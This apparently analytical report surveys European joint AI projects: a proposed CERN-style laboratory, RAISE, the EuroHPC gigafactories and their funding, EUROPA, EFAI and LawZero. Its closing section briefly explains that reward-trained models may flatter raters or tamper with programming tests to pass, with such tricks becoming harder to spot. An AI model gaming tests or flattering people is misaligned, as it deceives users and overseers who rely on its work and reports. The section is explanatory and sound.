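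Researchers would work together at a single site, preferably in a large city that already attracts AI talent. The computers would be housed elsewhere, on one to five campuses with plenty of electricity. The think tank rejects the politically easier option of a computer centre in every member state, because the chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

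A board of political representatives from the member states would have ultimate control, while the laboratory's managers would make the daily decisions. The Centre for Future Generations prefers politicians to scientists or industry leaders on the board because AI is already a political matter, and a board that looked neutral might only hide political influence.

Two independent expert boards would advise the politicians. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the rules on security and release and check that staff followed them. These rules would become stricter as models passed set levels of capability. The Mission Alignment Board would draft a plan for changing the institution's governance as the stakes rose, for example by requiring more people to approve a major release. These are sensible precautions, but the member states would make the final decisions, and nothing in the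 design would stop them from releasing a model against the experts' advice.

Membership would have two tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research. The founders would include the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These last three have strong AI research, and including them from the start would show later applicants that non-EU countries could join. Important decisions, such as admitting new members, could require large majorities of both the full members and the founders.

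The laboratory would be a joint undertaking, a legal form for research and technology bodies that Article 187 of the EU treaty allows the Union to create. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that the think tank commissioned, compared six existing institutions, including CERN, and found this form the most suitable. A joint undertaking can take public and private money, sell products and admit non-EU states. It is also quicker to set up than a treaty organisation like CERN, which usually takes years. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys supercomputers for the EU and participating states, began work ten months after it was proposed.

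EuroHPC's difficulty in hiring is also a warning. The EU's auditors found that it had hired only 21 more people, for a total of 36, which EuroHPC blamed on a small administrative staff and a shortage of specialists. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that a new joint undertaking could avoid the rules on pay and nationality that EuroHPC adopted voluntarily. Even if it could, it would need to hire 3,000 people in the most competitive labour market in technology.

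### Whether it would train frontier models

The design allows for frontier models but does not make them the main purpose. In 2024 the think tank advised Europe against trying to beat American companies with the same methods, because those companies have more experience and better infrastructure. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect. These might include AI that combines neural networks with formal logic, systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

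It would also train large general-purpose models, partly to earn money and partly to gain experience. If open-weight models from other developers kept up with the best closed models, the laboratory would mostly build on them. If they became dangerous enough for governments to restrict their release, it would train the next generation of closed models itself, under high security. The 2025 blueprint is more ambitious and calls for an institution that could advance the most capable AI systems in the world, though not necessarily from the start.

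Events since then favour the second course. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the American cut-off of June 2026 showed that a government can suddenly withhold access to closed models. By the think tank's reasoning, the laboratory should now plan to train its own frontier models. But it would have to divide its computing power among several programmes, and the blueprint reserves at least a quarter of its resources for fundamental research. A company with the same number of chips could use far more of them to train one model.

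The research programmes may be the part of the plan that helps safety most. The think tank argues that the companies mostly copy one another, so their approaches are strongly correlated. A ninth developer that built its models on different principles might notice failures that the others missed.

European companies would be partners and customers of the laboratory. They could fund particular programmes, or contribute staff and data, in return for part of the intellectual property. They could advise on how to run the laboratory but would have no vote. At first the laboratory would publish its models' weights for anyone to use. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to approved firms instead. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell only access to them.

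Nothing in the plan would require a company to stop training its own models. Some might stop voluntarily if they could license a better one, as the Oxford Martin paper predicts under its own proposal. But the laboratory would also rent out spare computing capacity, which a European start-up could use to train a competing model.

### From a research council to RAISE

In her political guidelines for 2024–2029, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The International Center for Future Generations thought her promise made the idea credible, because she had carried out other large initiatives in her first term.

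At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, but the gigafactories she announced there were not a research institution. The initiative closest to the AI research council she had promised is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is part of the Commission's strategy for AI in science. It is meant to help researchers in every field use AI.

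The public money comes mainly through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's initiative on AI for science as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe funding calls that researchers can apply to over the next few years. These grants pay for projects at existing universities and institutes, but do not give a new laboratory the secure long-term income that CERN gets under its treaty.

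In October 2026 the Commission began collecting private contributions as well. According to The Brussels Times, it launched the scheme at a summit in Dublin with pledges from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, the drug company Sanofi, the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Donors can offer access to AI models, computing time, software licences, data or training, and some may give money or fund fellowships. They must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review progress every year. It also opened three linked websites, the RAISE Hub, Forum and Observatory, to bring together information, resources and research communities.

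Researchers short of computing time will find this useful. But it does not make European science less dependent on existing developers, and may make it more dependent, because a laboratory that builds its work around a donated Google model will find it harder to switch later.

### The CERN–Mistral model

The Commission announced one partnership under RAISE that involves CERN itself. CERN and Mistral have signed a statement of intent to build Flare, which the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics. A foundation model learns from a very large body of data, and users can then adapt it to many tasks.

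A CERN spokesperson told Reuters that CERN has used AI for a decade to turn raw detector signals into pictures of collisions, with several tools for each step. Flare is meant to replace some of these tools. The need for such tools is growing because CERN already holds about a million terabytes of data from its largest accelerator and expects ten times as many collisions after an upgrade around 2030.

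A model trained on simulated collisions instead of text learns which particles tend to appear together and what traces they leave in a detector. It doesn't learn to write a computer program, read a contract or plan an experiment, because its data don't cover these tasks. Flare is general only within physics. CERN and Mistral say their models could later serve other sciences, but they haven't announced a budget or a completion date.

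The project could help Mistral indirectly by giving its engineers practice with an unusually large scientific dataset. It does not create a new family of frontier models, and neither partner presents it as a rival to the leading general-purpose models.

### One centre or a network

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of taking a popular idea and changing its meaning. They find no trace of the CERN model in the gigafactories or in the AI for science programme. They stress that CERN, besides having a treaty and public funding, brings people, money and machines together in one place. Scientists from all the member states work there for a time and then take what they learned back to their universities and companies.

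The criticism is accurate, but it also applies to the Centre for Future Generations' plan. That laboratory would take private money and be set up under an EU regulation instead of a treaty. It would meet the test of concentration, but fail those of purely public funding and independence from the Commission's legal framework. The Centre accepts this because it thinks a treaty would take too long.

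Swissinfo reports that the EU plans a network of hubs that would share resources among member states and private partners because, unlike CERN, it wants to promote innovation and production as well as basic research. A network also avoids much of the kind of dispute over location that nearly stopped CERN from building its second large accelerator.

Physicists had to gather in Geneva because nobody can divide an accelerator among twelve countries. A biologist who uses AI to study proteins can work well from Lisbon or Warsaw, so a network suits RAISE. It would suit a frontier laboratory badly, because the laboratory's computers and researchers need to be close together. The Commission's design is therefore reasonable for the programme it created, but that programme is much less than von der Leyen promised.

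CERN's founders chose Geneva partly because Switzerland was neutral, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted Switzerland to be a founder of its proposed CERN for AI. But the Commission's initiative was normally for EU members, and in early 2025 the Swiss government was not discussing membership or a Swiss site with Brussels. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that Swiss access would depend entirely on politics. He worried that the EU might treat AI as a strategic field and exclude outsiders, as it already does in parts of cybersecurity. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because the EU had not yet chosen any locations.

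Membership matters less for a grant programme than for a shared laboratory. Swiss universities have been back in Horizon Europe since January 2025, so their researchers can probably apply for much of the money for AI in science without Switzerland joining anything new. A frontier laboratory with secret research and valuable model weights would have to decide who could enter and who could vote.

### The effect on the number of developers

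If Europe built the laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations and it reached the frontier, the number of frontier lineages would rise from eight to nine, because American and Chinese companies would continue theirs and no European company would have one to give up. The number would stay at eight if the laboratory remained a research institute or trained models that stayed behind the frontier.

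A joint laboratory could later absorb national projects, as happened to Britain's, but only within Europe. Governments that paid for the laboratory might stop subsidising national champions or buying their models, as Britain stopped paying for its Nimrod accelerator. Mistral would be the most exposed, though the loss of its model line would not change the number of model lines at the frontier. France would have good reason to resist, just as Britain hesitated to join CERN when it had advanced accelerators of its own.

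RAISE leaves the number at eight. The scientists it supports will use models from Mistral, Google DeepMind and other existing developers, or train specialised ones such as Flare.

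## The EU's AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre where many organisations can train and run AI models. Groups of companies will build and operate the European ones, and the EU and its member states will support them by buying computing time in advance. Ursula von der Leyen compared these sites with CERN in 2025.

### Factories and gigafactories

The legal basis for the gigafactories is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January 2026. It made EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, responsible for choosing and supporting them. EuroHPC already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories", which give start-ups and other small companies free help and access to its supercomputers. The Council expects even the most advanced of these to develop mainly mid-range models. A gigafactory should be able to handle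 very large ones, from training to everyday use.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the minimum size of a gigafactory by comparison with Jupiter, the German supercomputer, which has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A medium-sized gigafactory needs the equivalent of 75,000 H100s, roughly three times as much, and a large one needs 100,000. EuroHPC uses the H100 only as a unit of performance and wants bidders to install newer chips. If one new chip did the work of two and a half H100s, a large site would need only 40,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the requirement when it reports at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips at each site.

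A large site can also be split across several locations. A bid qualifies if one location has 75,000 H100 equivalents and others, even in another country, make up the rest. This makes it easier for governments to share a project, but a split site is less suited to training a single very large model.

### Buying computing time in advance

The Council gave EuroHPC two ways to support a gigafactory. It could pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part, or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time. A consortium that wins a contract raises the money, buys the chips and has up to 18 months to open the site. The EU and the states start paying only after EuroHPC has audited the site, and they pay in instalments over five years. The builders therefore carry most of the risk, but they can show their banks that a large customer, which EuroHPC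 calls an "anchor customer", has already signed.

The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the states that support the site must at least match its contribution. If they match the maximum exactly, public money covers 34% of the equipment cost. Commission officials said that public money would not exceed 35% of the total investment, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites Politico. The public share of the total should be lower, because the builders must pay for the buildings, electricity and staff themselves.

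EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites in two lots.

| Terms | Lot 1, medium sites | Lot 2, large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

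If every site received the maximum, the EU would spend €5 billion and the states at least as much, which is where the €10 billion in public money in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* comes from. The Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. In February 2025 it had announced a €20 billion fund for up to five sites, so the plan now has more sites and half as much public money.

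Even the €10 billion is uncertain. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed on. The 17% limit may also reduce the payments. A large site would have to spend nearly €6 billion on computing equipment alone to receive its full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

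If the later funding never came and no site expanded, the seven sites would together have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents instead of 600,000. Four of them could be about as large as the Jupiter supercomputer, and the other three could be less than twice its size.

### The states that pledged and the states that declined

A state that wanted a gigafactory on its territory had to commit money before the call opened, as EuroHPC JU explains in its guidance to bidders. Eighteen of the 27 member states pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Politico's account of a Commission document. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each offered €100 million for a medium site. Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece each offered €200 million for a large one. Germany has set aside another €800 million, which matches the most the EU would add to expand a large site.

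Other states are supporting a neighbour's bid. Ireland promised €10 million for a site in France, while Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania together promised €36 million for one in Poland. Some of the smaller contributors hope to get a minor centre of their own, connected to the main one. Poland has also signed an agreement with Czechia on a joint project and shared access to computing power, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, although both countries have pledged money for a site at home.

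Five states are thus competing for three large sites, but there are about as many medium sites as states that want one. Unless several consortia bid from the same country, EuroHPC may have to either accept a weak bid for a medium site or leave one unawarded.

The nine states that made no pledge are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. Pressure on national budgets was the main reason. The Dutch government wrote in March that its current budget had no room for the commitment and it preferred to develop AI infrastructure flexibly instead of reserving a large sum. Some governments had already paid for smaller AI centres and wanted to concentrate on those. Companies from these countries can still join a consortium elsewhere.

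### The delays

The Commission originally planned to open the call at the end of 2025, but it opened later, with bids due on 12 November 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that none had arrived by 22 October, and that the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December. The repeated delays suggest that the bidders, the governments or both were not ready. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of this, since companies often submit large tenders at the last moment.

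On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 but kept 3 December for large sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the later date gives states time to finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. On 25 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The Spanish legal news site El Derecho says the extra weeks are meant to give bidders time to prepare.

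Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, told reporters in Lisbon that the first delay was very regrettable. She explained that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together.

In July, EuroHPC JU promised in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) to select the winners in early 2027, and El Derecho still gave that date after the latest delay. That date is realistic for the large sites but tight for the medium ones, whose bids aren't due until February. If the winners signed contracts in spring 2027 and used the full 18 months, the first sites would open in autumn 2028. They would then have up to a year to expand once the new EU money was available, so a full-sized gigafactory is unlikely before 2029.

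Eighteen months is also short for building a data centre. Rzeczpospolita cites an industry association's finding that a data centre in Poland takes about 49 months on average, including 25 months of waiting for decisions, appeals and approvals. The timetable therefore favours companies already building a site, such as České Radiokomunikace, a Czech operator that wants to turn its new data centre near Prague into a gigafactory. According to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, the centre will operate even if the bid fails. Such a bid is safer for EuroHPC, but some of the public money would pay for capacity that companies were going to build anyway.

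### The Spanish bid

Spain is competing for a large site. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists the partners as the state technology investment company SETT, the regional government of Catalonia, the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Banco Santander, and Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company best known for compressing existing models so that they run on fewer chips. None of the partners has trained a frontier model, but the task is to finance, build and run a data centre, which suits a bank, a construction group and a telecoms company.

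The consortium would have to open with at least 40,000 H100 equivalents. The EU and Spain would each buy €200 million of computing time, provided that the equipment cost at least €1.2 billion, paying a combined €80 million a year for five years. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour per H100 equivalent, that would buy 40 million GPU-hours a year, enough to run about 4,600 of the 40,000 (11%) continuously. Even at half the price, the consortium would have to find other customers for more than three-quarters of its capacity.

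EuroHPC wants to reserve 60% of the public computing time at large sites for machines and software for developing models, mostly for scientists and programmers. The other 40% would go to ready-made AI services, which suit public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. At medium sites, the split would be even.

In September, Economía Digital said the Spanish bid was far from meeting the EU's timetable, and by late October the consortium had still not applied. The digital minister, Óscar López, nevertheless repeated that Spain would host one of the first gigafactories. His government has also been negotiating a joint bid with Portugal. A joint bid would remove one rival, but the two countries would have to agree on where to put the main site, and the EU would divide its money between them according to the capacity in each country. Portugal has kept its own bid ready. On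 26 November its government guaranteed the project a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if the bid won.

### American chips

Every bidder will depend on American chip designers. In December 2025 Virkkunen said that the EU could not yet develop and make the chips itself and planned to buy them from outside (Orru, 2025, *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*). After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware.

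Having three suppliers may give the builders some bargaining power over prices, but not over American export policy, because all three are American. A letter of intent would not oblige the US government to allow a sale. A finished gigafactory could keep running if exports stopped, but about 380,000 of the planned 600,000 H100 equivalents belong to the expansion, so the builders would buy most of the capacity later, under the export rules in force at the time.

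EuroHPC expects each site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but it only encourages bidders to consider European chips for the expansion. Putting software first is reasonable, because a gigafactory full of slower European chips would attract few customers. The rules may increase dependence on foreign chips at first. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that stricter chip performance requirements are pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

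### Doubtful demand and foreign tenants

Public purchases cover only part of the capacity, so a gigafactory needs commercial tenants, and there may not be enough of them. Three participants in the process said the industry's early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report by the portal Reporter. Industry experts in the same report said very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for using finished models, and complained that EuroHPC requires an equal split between the two.

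The complaint about the equal division of computing time is less serious than the doubt about demand for training. The division applies only to the time that the public buys at medium sites, and EuroHPC can adjust it in later contracts. The builders may rent out the rest however they like. But the Council justified the gigafactories partly by the needs of the next generation of frontier models. If most customers only want to use finished models, several smaller data centres would serve them as well as one very large one.

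There is some evidence of demand. Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise have signed agreements with the Czech bidder and together want tens of megawatts of capacity, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. A large gigafactory needs at least 150 megawatts and a medium one 120, so two such tenants could fill a substantial part of a site. But Multiverse is also a partner in the Spanish bid. If several consortia count the same few customers, total demand will look larger than it is.

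The companies that most obviously need so much capacity are American. EuroHPC allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to become anchor customers too and to run their part of the site without meeting all of its sovereignty conditions. Open Future, a think tank that works on digital public goods, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the scheme may therefore rely on the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. Operators of European data centres already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts repay the investment quickly. Open Future also objects that building on this scale steers European AI towards methods that need this much capacity before anyone knows whether European developers will want them.

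EuroHPC responds that large foreign customers can make a site viable at first, while the operator gradually finds more European ones. Bidders must submit a plan with dates for adding European customers. A company under European control must lead each consortium, and the site's own operating data must stay in the EU. Operators must also screen all users, including those who rent through a hyperscaler. If giving a foreign organisation access raises concerns about the EU's security or autonomy, a public body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site must approve it.

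These safeguards protect the building and its management fairly well, but they do less for a European hospital that uses an American cloud service inside the gigafactory, since the American company would still control the service. The plan to bring in more European customers also depends on whether they sign up. If they don't, the public body will have to choose between tolerating the hyperscaler and risking the site's income.

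### Why a gigafactory is not a lineage

A gigafactory rents out machines and does not train models, so under the counting rule j and a are both 0 and the number of frontier lineages stays at eight. A tenant could still add a lineage indirectly, for example if a European company reached the frontier with rented machines. OpenAI has expressed interest in joining consortia, but training its next model in a gigafactory would not add a lineage.

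| Main tenants | Frontier lineages |
|---|---|
| An existing frontier developer from abroad | 8 |
| Public bodies that use ready-made models | 8 |
| Hundreds of small companies that tune open-weight models | 8 |
| One European developer that reaches the frontier there | 9 |
| Two European developers that reach it at separate sites | 10 |

None of these outcomes would make an American or Chinese developer stop. A gigafactory could even strengthen existing developers, because the ready-made services may include commercial models from any developer that meets EuroHPC's conditions. A ministry with free access to such a model has less reason to pay for a new one.

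### Allocation rules that favour one developer or many

The eleventh paragraph of the regulation's article on gigafactories gives the EU its clearest way to support a single developer. It lets EuroHPC hold an EU-wide competition and give one or more winners free computing time to develop open frontier models. The tender would also help a single large project, because governments can ask an operator for one undivided block of machines for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large foundation model. But the operator has to provide the block only "on a best-efforts basis" and could say that other customers had already booked the machines.

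The Spanish example shows roughly how much computing power one developer could get. Of the 40 million GPU-hours that the EU and Spain would buy each year, 24 million would be for developing models. One developer using all of those hours could do a training run of about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, given the 4 × 10^14 operations a second that an H100 can sustain. That is roughly seven times the figure Scher and colleagues give for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. To finish in three months, the developer would need 11,000 of the site's 40,000 processors at once.

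Dividing the same hours equally among 500 small companies would give each one five or six processors for the year, enough to tune an existing model but not to pre-train one near the frontier.

Several rules favour this wider distribution. The EU's computing time is free for public bodies, for innovation by small and growing companies, and for industrial research that certain EU programmes fund. EuroHPC must also reserve some of this time for EU-funded research. If one type of user gets a disproportionate share of the time relative to demand, EuroHPC must correct the imbalance. A frontier developer that took most of the hours would probably cause such an imbalance.

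The computing time is also split among owners. The EU and the states each receive hours in proportion to what they pay, so EuroHPC controls only about half of the public share. A national government can reserve its half for domestic companies. Germany and France might each support a different developer, and neither developer would have enough hours at one site for a very large training run. Even if the two countries agreed on a single project, they could combine their time only by splitting the work between distant sites or trading hours with each other.

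A competition with one winner would at least let EuroHPC attach safety conditions to a large training run, such as outside tests before release. But the regulation requires the winners to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. If EuroHPC took this to mean publishing the weights, nobody could withdraw a dangerous model afterwards. Controlled access would be safer for a frontier model, and the regulation's wording may allow it.

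Because the commercial tenants will use most of the machines, they will probably affect the number of developers more than any of these rules. A long contract with Mistral could do more for a new European lineage than the public competition, but a long contract with a hyperscaler would leave fewer machines for both. The public body can refuse a foreign tenant on security or autonomy grounds. That would free capacity for European developers, but only those that can afford to rent thousands of processors for months could use it to train a base model.

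## Models and laboratories that states already fund together

In 2026 several governments went beyond gigafactories, which only rent out machines, and agreed to pay for the development of AI itself. The EU chose a consortium called EUROPA to build a large open model. Seven European states launched a research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), and Canada and Germany promised money to LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal. None of these projects requires an existing frontier developer to stop work. They differ in how likely they are to produce a new frontier developer, and in how much it would resemble the existing ones.

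### EUROPA

In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters. On 19 June it chose the EUROPA consortium as the only winner (Pala, 2026). The model must cover all 24 official EU languages, and the consortium will make it openly available to businesses, researchers and public institutions.

Domyn, which leads EUROPA, was founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius. It specialises in models that customers such as banks and public administrations run on their own machines, so their data never passes through an outside cloud. According to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026), the consortium also includes Fraunhofer, a large German network of applied research institutes. Clubic says Mistral seemed an obvious candidate because it sells sovereign AI to the French armed forces ministry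 and the European Patent Office.

EUROPA is a joint project only in a limited sense. The EU and participating states provide computing time through EuroHPC, and the Commission sets the conditions, but a company leads the work and no council of member states directs it.

The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, on supercomputers suited to AI. Domyn's own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips is probably the larger resource. EuroHPC would need about 230,000 such chips, nearly ten times the number of processors in Jupiter, for 2.5% of its capacity to match that cluster. *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay from AI Central, describes the award as capacity that no private European company has replicated. This is hard to believe, because the same essay reports that Mistral raised $830 million in debt backed by 13,800 Nvidia processors in a new data centre near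 Paris.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's quality. Meta published an open model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and it is far behind the frontier today. EUROPA also plans a "mixture of experts", a design that divides much of the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A model with 400 billion parameters might use 40 billion at a time. It would then need far less computing to train than a model of the same size that used all of them, which makes the project more affordable but also makes the parameter count a less impressive figure.

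It is unclear whether EUROPA will train its model from scratch. The mandate to build a frontier model on European supercomputers suggests it will. But the consortium could instead take the published weights of a large Chinese model and continue training it on text in 24 languages. Either model would keep working if a foreign government cut off access to its own companies' systems, the danger Clubic refers to. Only training from scratch would let Europe check all the training data for faults.

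Even a new base model might have no successor, because the computing time covers only one year. Given the computing available, the model will probably stay behind the frontier anyway, so there would still be eight frontier lineages.

The language requirement has a clearer benefit. AI Central argues that private investors favour languages with large markets, so they put off full coverage of smaller ones. A public competition can require Maltese and Lithuanian. This should help a court or tax office in a small country, but it will do little for programming or scientific reasoning, where the leading developers compete hardest. AI Central also objects that the EU has no fallback if its only winner fails. This was a reasonable worry in June, but European governments have since backed other laboratories.

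Clubic links the decision to alarm over American export restrictions on AI models. The June cut-off may have made the result seem more urgent, but it could not have prompted the competition, which the Commission had opened four months earlier.

### A laboratory owned by seven states

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than a university can provide.

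The states would own the laboratory through an EDIC, or European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that several EU countries can set up to run a shared digital project. According to the news site Libnanews, the EDIC would pool public computing time and be the shareholder of a separate non-profit company. That company would hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate computing time to them. This comes closer to a joint project than EUROPA does, because the states would own the organisation that does the research. Separating the company from the EDIC should make it harder for ministers to interfere with individual projects, although much depends on the powers the founders give the EDIC.

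Most of this does not exist yet.

| Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In place | The group of seven founding states and an advisory committee |
| Pledged | €800 million from private partners over five years |
| Under study | 100 million GPU-hours a year from public computers, for five years |
| In preparation | The EDIC and the laboratory's company |
| Undecided | The director, the first research programmes, each state's share and the licences for results |

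The private partners include AMD, the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Their €800 million comes to €160 million a year, only part of it in cash. The rest is computing time and help from engineers. The partners have not published the split. AMD's contribution could tie the laboratory to AMD's chips, which would be at odds with the project's aim of technological sovereignty.

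The public contribution is less certain. The Élysée says the states are "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour, so this would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously. Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, from Poland, describe the idea as still under study, and Paperjam's *IA*, from Luxembourg, reports that each state's exact commitment is undecided. These more cautious accounts are probably right, since each country must still complete its national procedures before it can join the EDIC.

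The headline figure of "more than €1 billion" for the first phase probably leaves out most of the public GPU-hours. If the part beyond the private €800 million, say €200 million, represented the value of 500 million GPU-hours over five years, each hour would be worth 40 cents, which is very cheap. The laboratory could end up with resources worth considerably more than €1 billion if the states deliver, or less than that if they do not.

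Libnanews notes that the computing hours will be most useful if the laboratory can gather enough processors at once for its largest experiments. If seven countries each set aside a few hundred processors on different machines, those processors would support many small projects but no very large one.

### From "Frontier" to "Future"

EFAI seems to have grown out of an earlier Franco-German plan with a slightly different name, the European Frontier AI Initiative. *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes the plan's aim to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". France, Germany and the Commission intended the initiative to become the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and to launch in the first quarter of 2026. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that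 the founders had not settled its funding, location or leadership.

By December the project had more members and a private pledge, but it still had no director. It is due to begin operating in 2027, and the organisers expect to announce more contributors in the second quarter.

The research plans have also moved away from competing directly with today's leading models. Bertuzzi's list of early priorities included AI agents, robotics, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as where a cup will land if a robot lets go of it. EFAI now presents its work as going beyond large language models to include world models, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. The future managers will choose the programmes, with advice from a committee that includes Bernhard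 Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS.

This is probably a sensible change. A laboratory with EFAI's resources would struggle to build a better chatbot than OpenAI or Anthropic, but a less crowded approach gives it some chance of finding something new. EFAI would also need to train at least some models from scratch, because published language models are at best a partial starting point for learning physics from video and simulation. But like CERN's particle model, a world model that steers robots well would not be a general-purpose frontier model. EFAI would add a frontier lineage only if its approach led to systems as general and capable as the best available at the time.

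EFAI could also add a frontier developer indirectly. Its founders hope that researchers will start companies from promising results, and under the earlier plan, private capital would take over successful projects. A start-up could use an EFAI discovery to reach the frontier. If the laboratory published the discovery, existing developers could use it too, and the large companies might gain more from it than the start-up because they have more chips.

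The founders have not worked out how to combine open science with new companies. A start-up may want exclusive rights to a method, while universities want to use it freely. The licences will also matter for safety. The Centre for Future Generations wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive research and to protect it from espionage. A laboratory that publishes nearly everything has fewer secrets to protect but is poorly suited to such work. EFAI could keep dangerous results confidential and publish the rest, but it would need rules for this before the first dangerous result appears.

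### LawZero

LawZero is closer to a working laboratory than EFAI is, because it already has researchers and a research programme. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Oxford Martin plan for a middle-power partnership, launched it in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the AI institute he founded in Québec. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero of up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026).

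Canada will contribute up to CAD 150 million and Germany up to €100 million (Mondaq, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the German share at more than CAD 160 million, so the two contributions total slightly more than the headline figure. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing site in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

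Governments can fund a project jointly without controlling it jointly. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. It falls just outside the definition of a joint project unless the two governments have a say in its decisions, but giving them one would remove some of that insulation. Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister, wants AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, also speaks of sovereignty, so neither government is likely to be a completely passive donor.

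LawZero calls its approach Scientist AI. The system would reason about evidence and predict what is true or what will happen, without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero expects it to speed up scientific research, improve understanding of AI risks and act as a guardrail for other developers' models. It is unclear whether LawZero will train its own base model or start from someone else's, and whether it will publish the weights.

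### Why the training aim matters

After pre-training, the leading developers turn a model into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) by rewarding it for completing tasks and for giving answers that people rate highly. A model can earn these rewards in ways its developers did not intend, such as flattering the person who rates the answer or tampering with a programming test to pass it. Further training can make these tricks rarer, but it can also make them harder to spot.

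Training for prediction alone rewards something different. Suppose a system gives a probability q that a statement is true. A common scoring rule awards ln q if the statement turns out to be true and ln(1 − q) if it turns out to be false. If statements of this kind are true with probability p, the average score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. For example, if 70% of such statements are true, the best answer is 70%, even if the user would prefer to hear 95%. LawZero's method may well be more complicated, but this is the basic reason why a pure predictor has less incentive to please or mislead.

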